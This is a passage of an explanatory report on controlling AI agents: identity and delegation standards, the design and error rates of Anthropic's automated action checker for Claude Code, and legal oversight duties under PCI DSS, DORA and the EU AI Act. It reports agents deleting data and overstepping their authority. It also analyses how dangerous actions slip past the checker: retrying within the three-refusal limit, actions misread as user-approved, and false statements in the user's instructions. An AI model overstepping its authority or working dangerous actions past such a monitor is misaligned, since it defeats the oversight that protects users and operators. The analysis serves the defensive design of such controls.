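AIMS is a proposal to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Otsuka and colleagues found that it combines existing standards sensibly but leaves important security sections unfinished. They rate SPIFFE as ready for use, though it covers identity and not permissions. Ibrahim and Li offer proofs and speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions, but these don't show that a company could run their system.

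According to Otsuka and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation's proposals for delegation rely on sending consent requests to the user, which brings back the problem of too many prompts. South also reports that no widely used protocol supports an agent that serves a whole team. If only one member of a chat group is allowed to see salaries, the agent's answer has to depend on who will read it.

NIST is still consulting. Booth and colleagues' paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the NCCoE has since published a summary of them. The NCCoE's first project would cover agents inside organisations but not unknown agents from outside, such as a customer's shopping agent. A company deploying agents today therefore has decent tools for identifying them and for a single delegation, but must build most of the rest itself or trust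 a vendor's version.

### How automated checkers decide

The deletions at Replit and Amazon showed that permissions alone are not enough, so some products also check individual actions. Anthropic has explained in detail how its checker for Claude Code works. Claude Code always reads files and searches text without a check. It also edits files inside the project folder without one, because a programmer can review and reverse those edits later. The checker handles all other actions, including running shell commands, sending requests to websites and starting sub-agents.

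The checker is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes all of the agent's written reasoning so the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes what the agent has read, since a web page or file might contain hidden instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it looks like an attack.

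A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision. In tests published in March 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

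Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The first stage alone would miss fewer than one dangerous action on average but would block about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would miss about two dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. Most users would choose both stages, and many would switch off a checker that blocked 850 harmless actions.

When the checker refuses an action, it returns a reason, and the agent tries a safer way to continue. The software asks the user to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is available, it ends the session. The user therefore learns about repeated refusals, but not about a dangerous action that the checker allowed.

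The three-refusal limit also gives an agent three chances to get a dangerous action past the checker before the software calls a person. If each action independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43% (1 − 0.83³). The figure is probably lower for an agent that keeps trying similar actions, because the checker is likely to refuse them again.

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A later version did better on planted commands, blocking 89% of them, but those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

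In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost. People also have difficulty with vague instructions, but the person who gave the instruction knows what it meant.

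Hiding information from the checker also makes some actions harder to assess. If an agent tries to cancel a job called abc123, the checker can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Sub-agents cause another problem because their instructions come from the main agent but look to a checker like a user's. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over and checks the sub-agent's actions when it returns the result, although the second check only issues a warning.

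A company might add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. If each missed 17% of dangerous actions and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 3% would get past both (0.17 × 0.17), but if they made the same mistakes, the share would still be 17%. Two models from one vendor may well make the same mistakes, and in March 2026 Anthropic's checker ran on one of Anthropic's own Claude models. A false statement in the user's instructions, such as calling a live database a test copy, could mislead both the agent and the checker.

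The customer also depends on the vendor, Anthropic, to supply the model, write the fixed part of its instructions and measure its mistakes. Customers can say which systems they trust, add actions to block and make exceptions. But if Anthropic changes the model, different actions may get through even though the customer has changed nothing. Customers can partly protect themselves by planting their own harmless test commands after each update. Outside evaluators have also found gaps in how AI laboratories monitor their own agents.

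Fixed rules depend less on one model. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that check each action against written conditions, such as a list of allowed recipients, and others that limit the agent's tools to certain files or websites. A rule produces the same result every time, and people can inspect it. Such rules will stop the report agent from emailing a stranger, but they won't stop it from sending the right person a report that includes customers' home addresses unless somebody thought to write a rule about that.

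### What the rules require of people

Companies can't hand all of this to software, because several rules require reviews or human oversight. The most specific for machine identities is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on businesses that handle card data. Organisations must review people's accounts at least every six months. Since March 2025, they have also had to review the access of application and system accounts, at an interval justified by their own risk analysis. They must correct any inappropriate access, and management must confirm that the remaining access is appropriate.

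The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. It does not mention access reviews, but auditors commonly ask for them as evidence that only the right people and programs can change financial records. In the EU, technical rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require financial firms to review and update access rights at least once a year for most systems and at least every six months for those that support critical functions. These rules cover generic accounts as well as those of named users.

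None of these rules clearly requires a person to review each system account individually. A company could reasonably propose to review templates instead, using software to flag the accounts that differ from them. The auditor or assessor would want to see that the list of accounts is complete and that the comparison works, so the company would need to test the comparison, for instance by deliberately changing a few accounts.

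The company would also need evidence that each account is still in use, or yearly confirmation from its owner. A rule that disables any account after 90 days without activity would catch many forgotten accounts, but it could also stop a program that runs only once a year.

An identity that lasts ten minutes will almost always be gone by the time of a half-yearly review, so the reviewer can realistically examine only the policy that created it and the logs it left behind.

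Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how a system behaves as well as what it can reach. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can get credit, and not to an ordinary backup agent. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. After a postponement, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems.

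Approving a policy beforehand would therefore not be enough to satisfy Article 14. If a company uses an agent to reject unsuitable job applications, a manager who approved the selection rules in January and never looked again would not be overseeing the agent in use. But the article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Under the article, oversight should suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The manager might review the rules, read a random sample of rejections each week, receive alerts about unusual patterns and have the power to halt the agent and reverse its decisions.

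Whether that oversight counts as effective under the Act would depend on how well it works. The Act sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, and a manager responsible for 1,000 of them could have a stop button but not know when to press it. A company could strengthen its case by planting faulty rejections in the weekly sample and recording how many the manager finds.

In one case, Article 14 requires people to check each result. When a system identifies a person remotely from a face or another physical feature, the organisation generally may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work.
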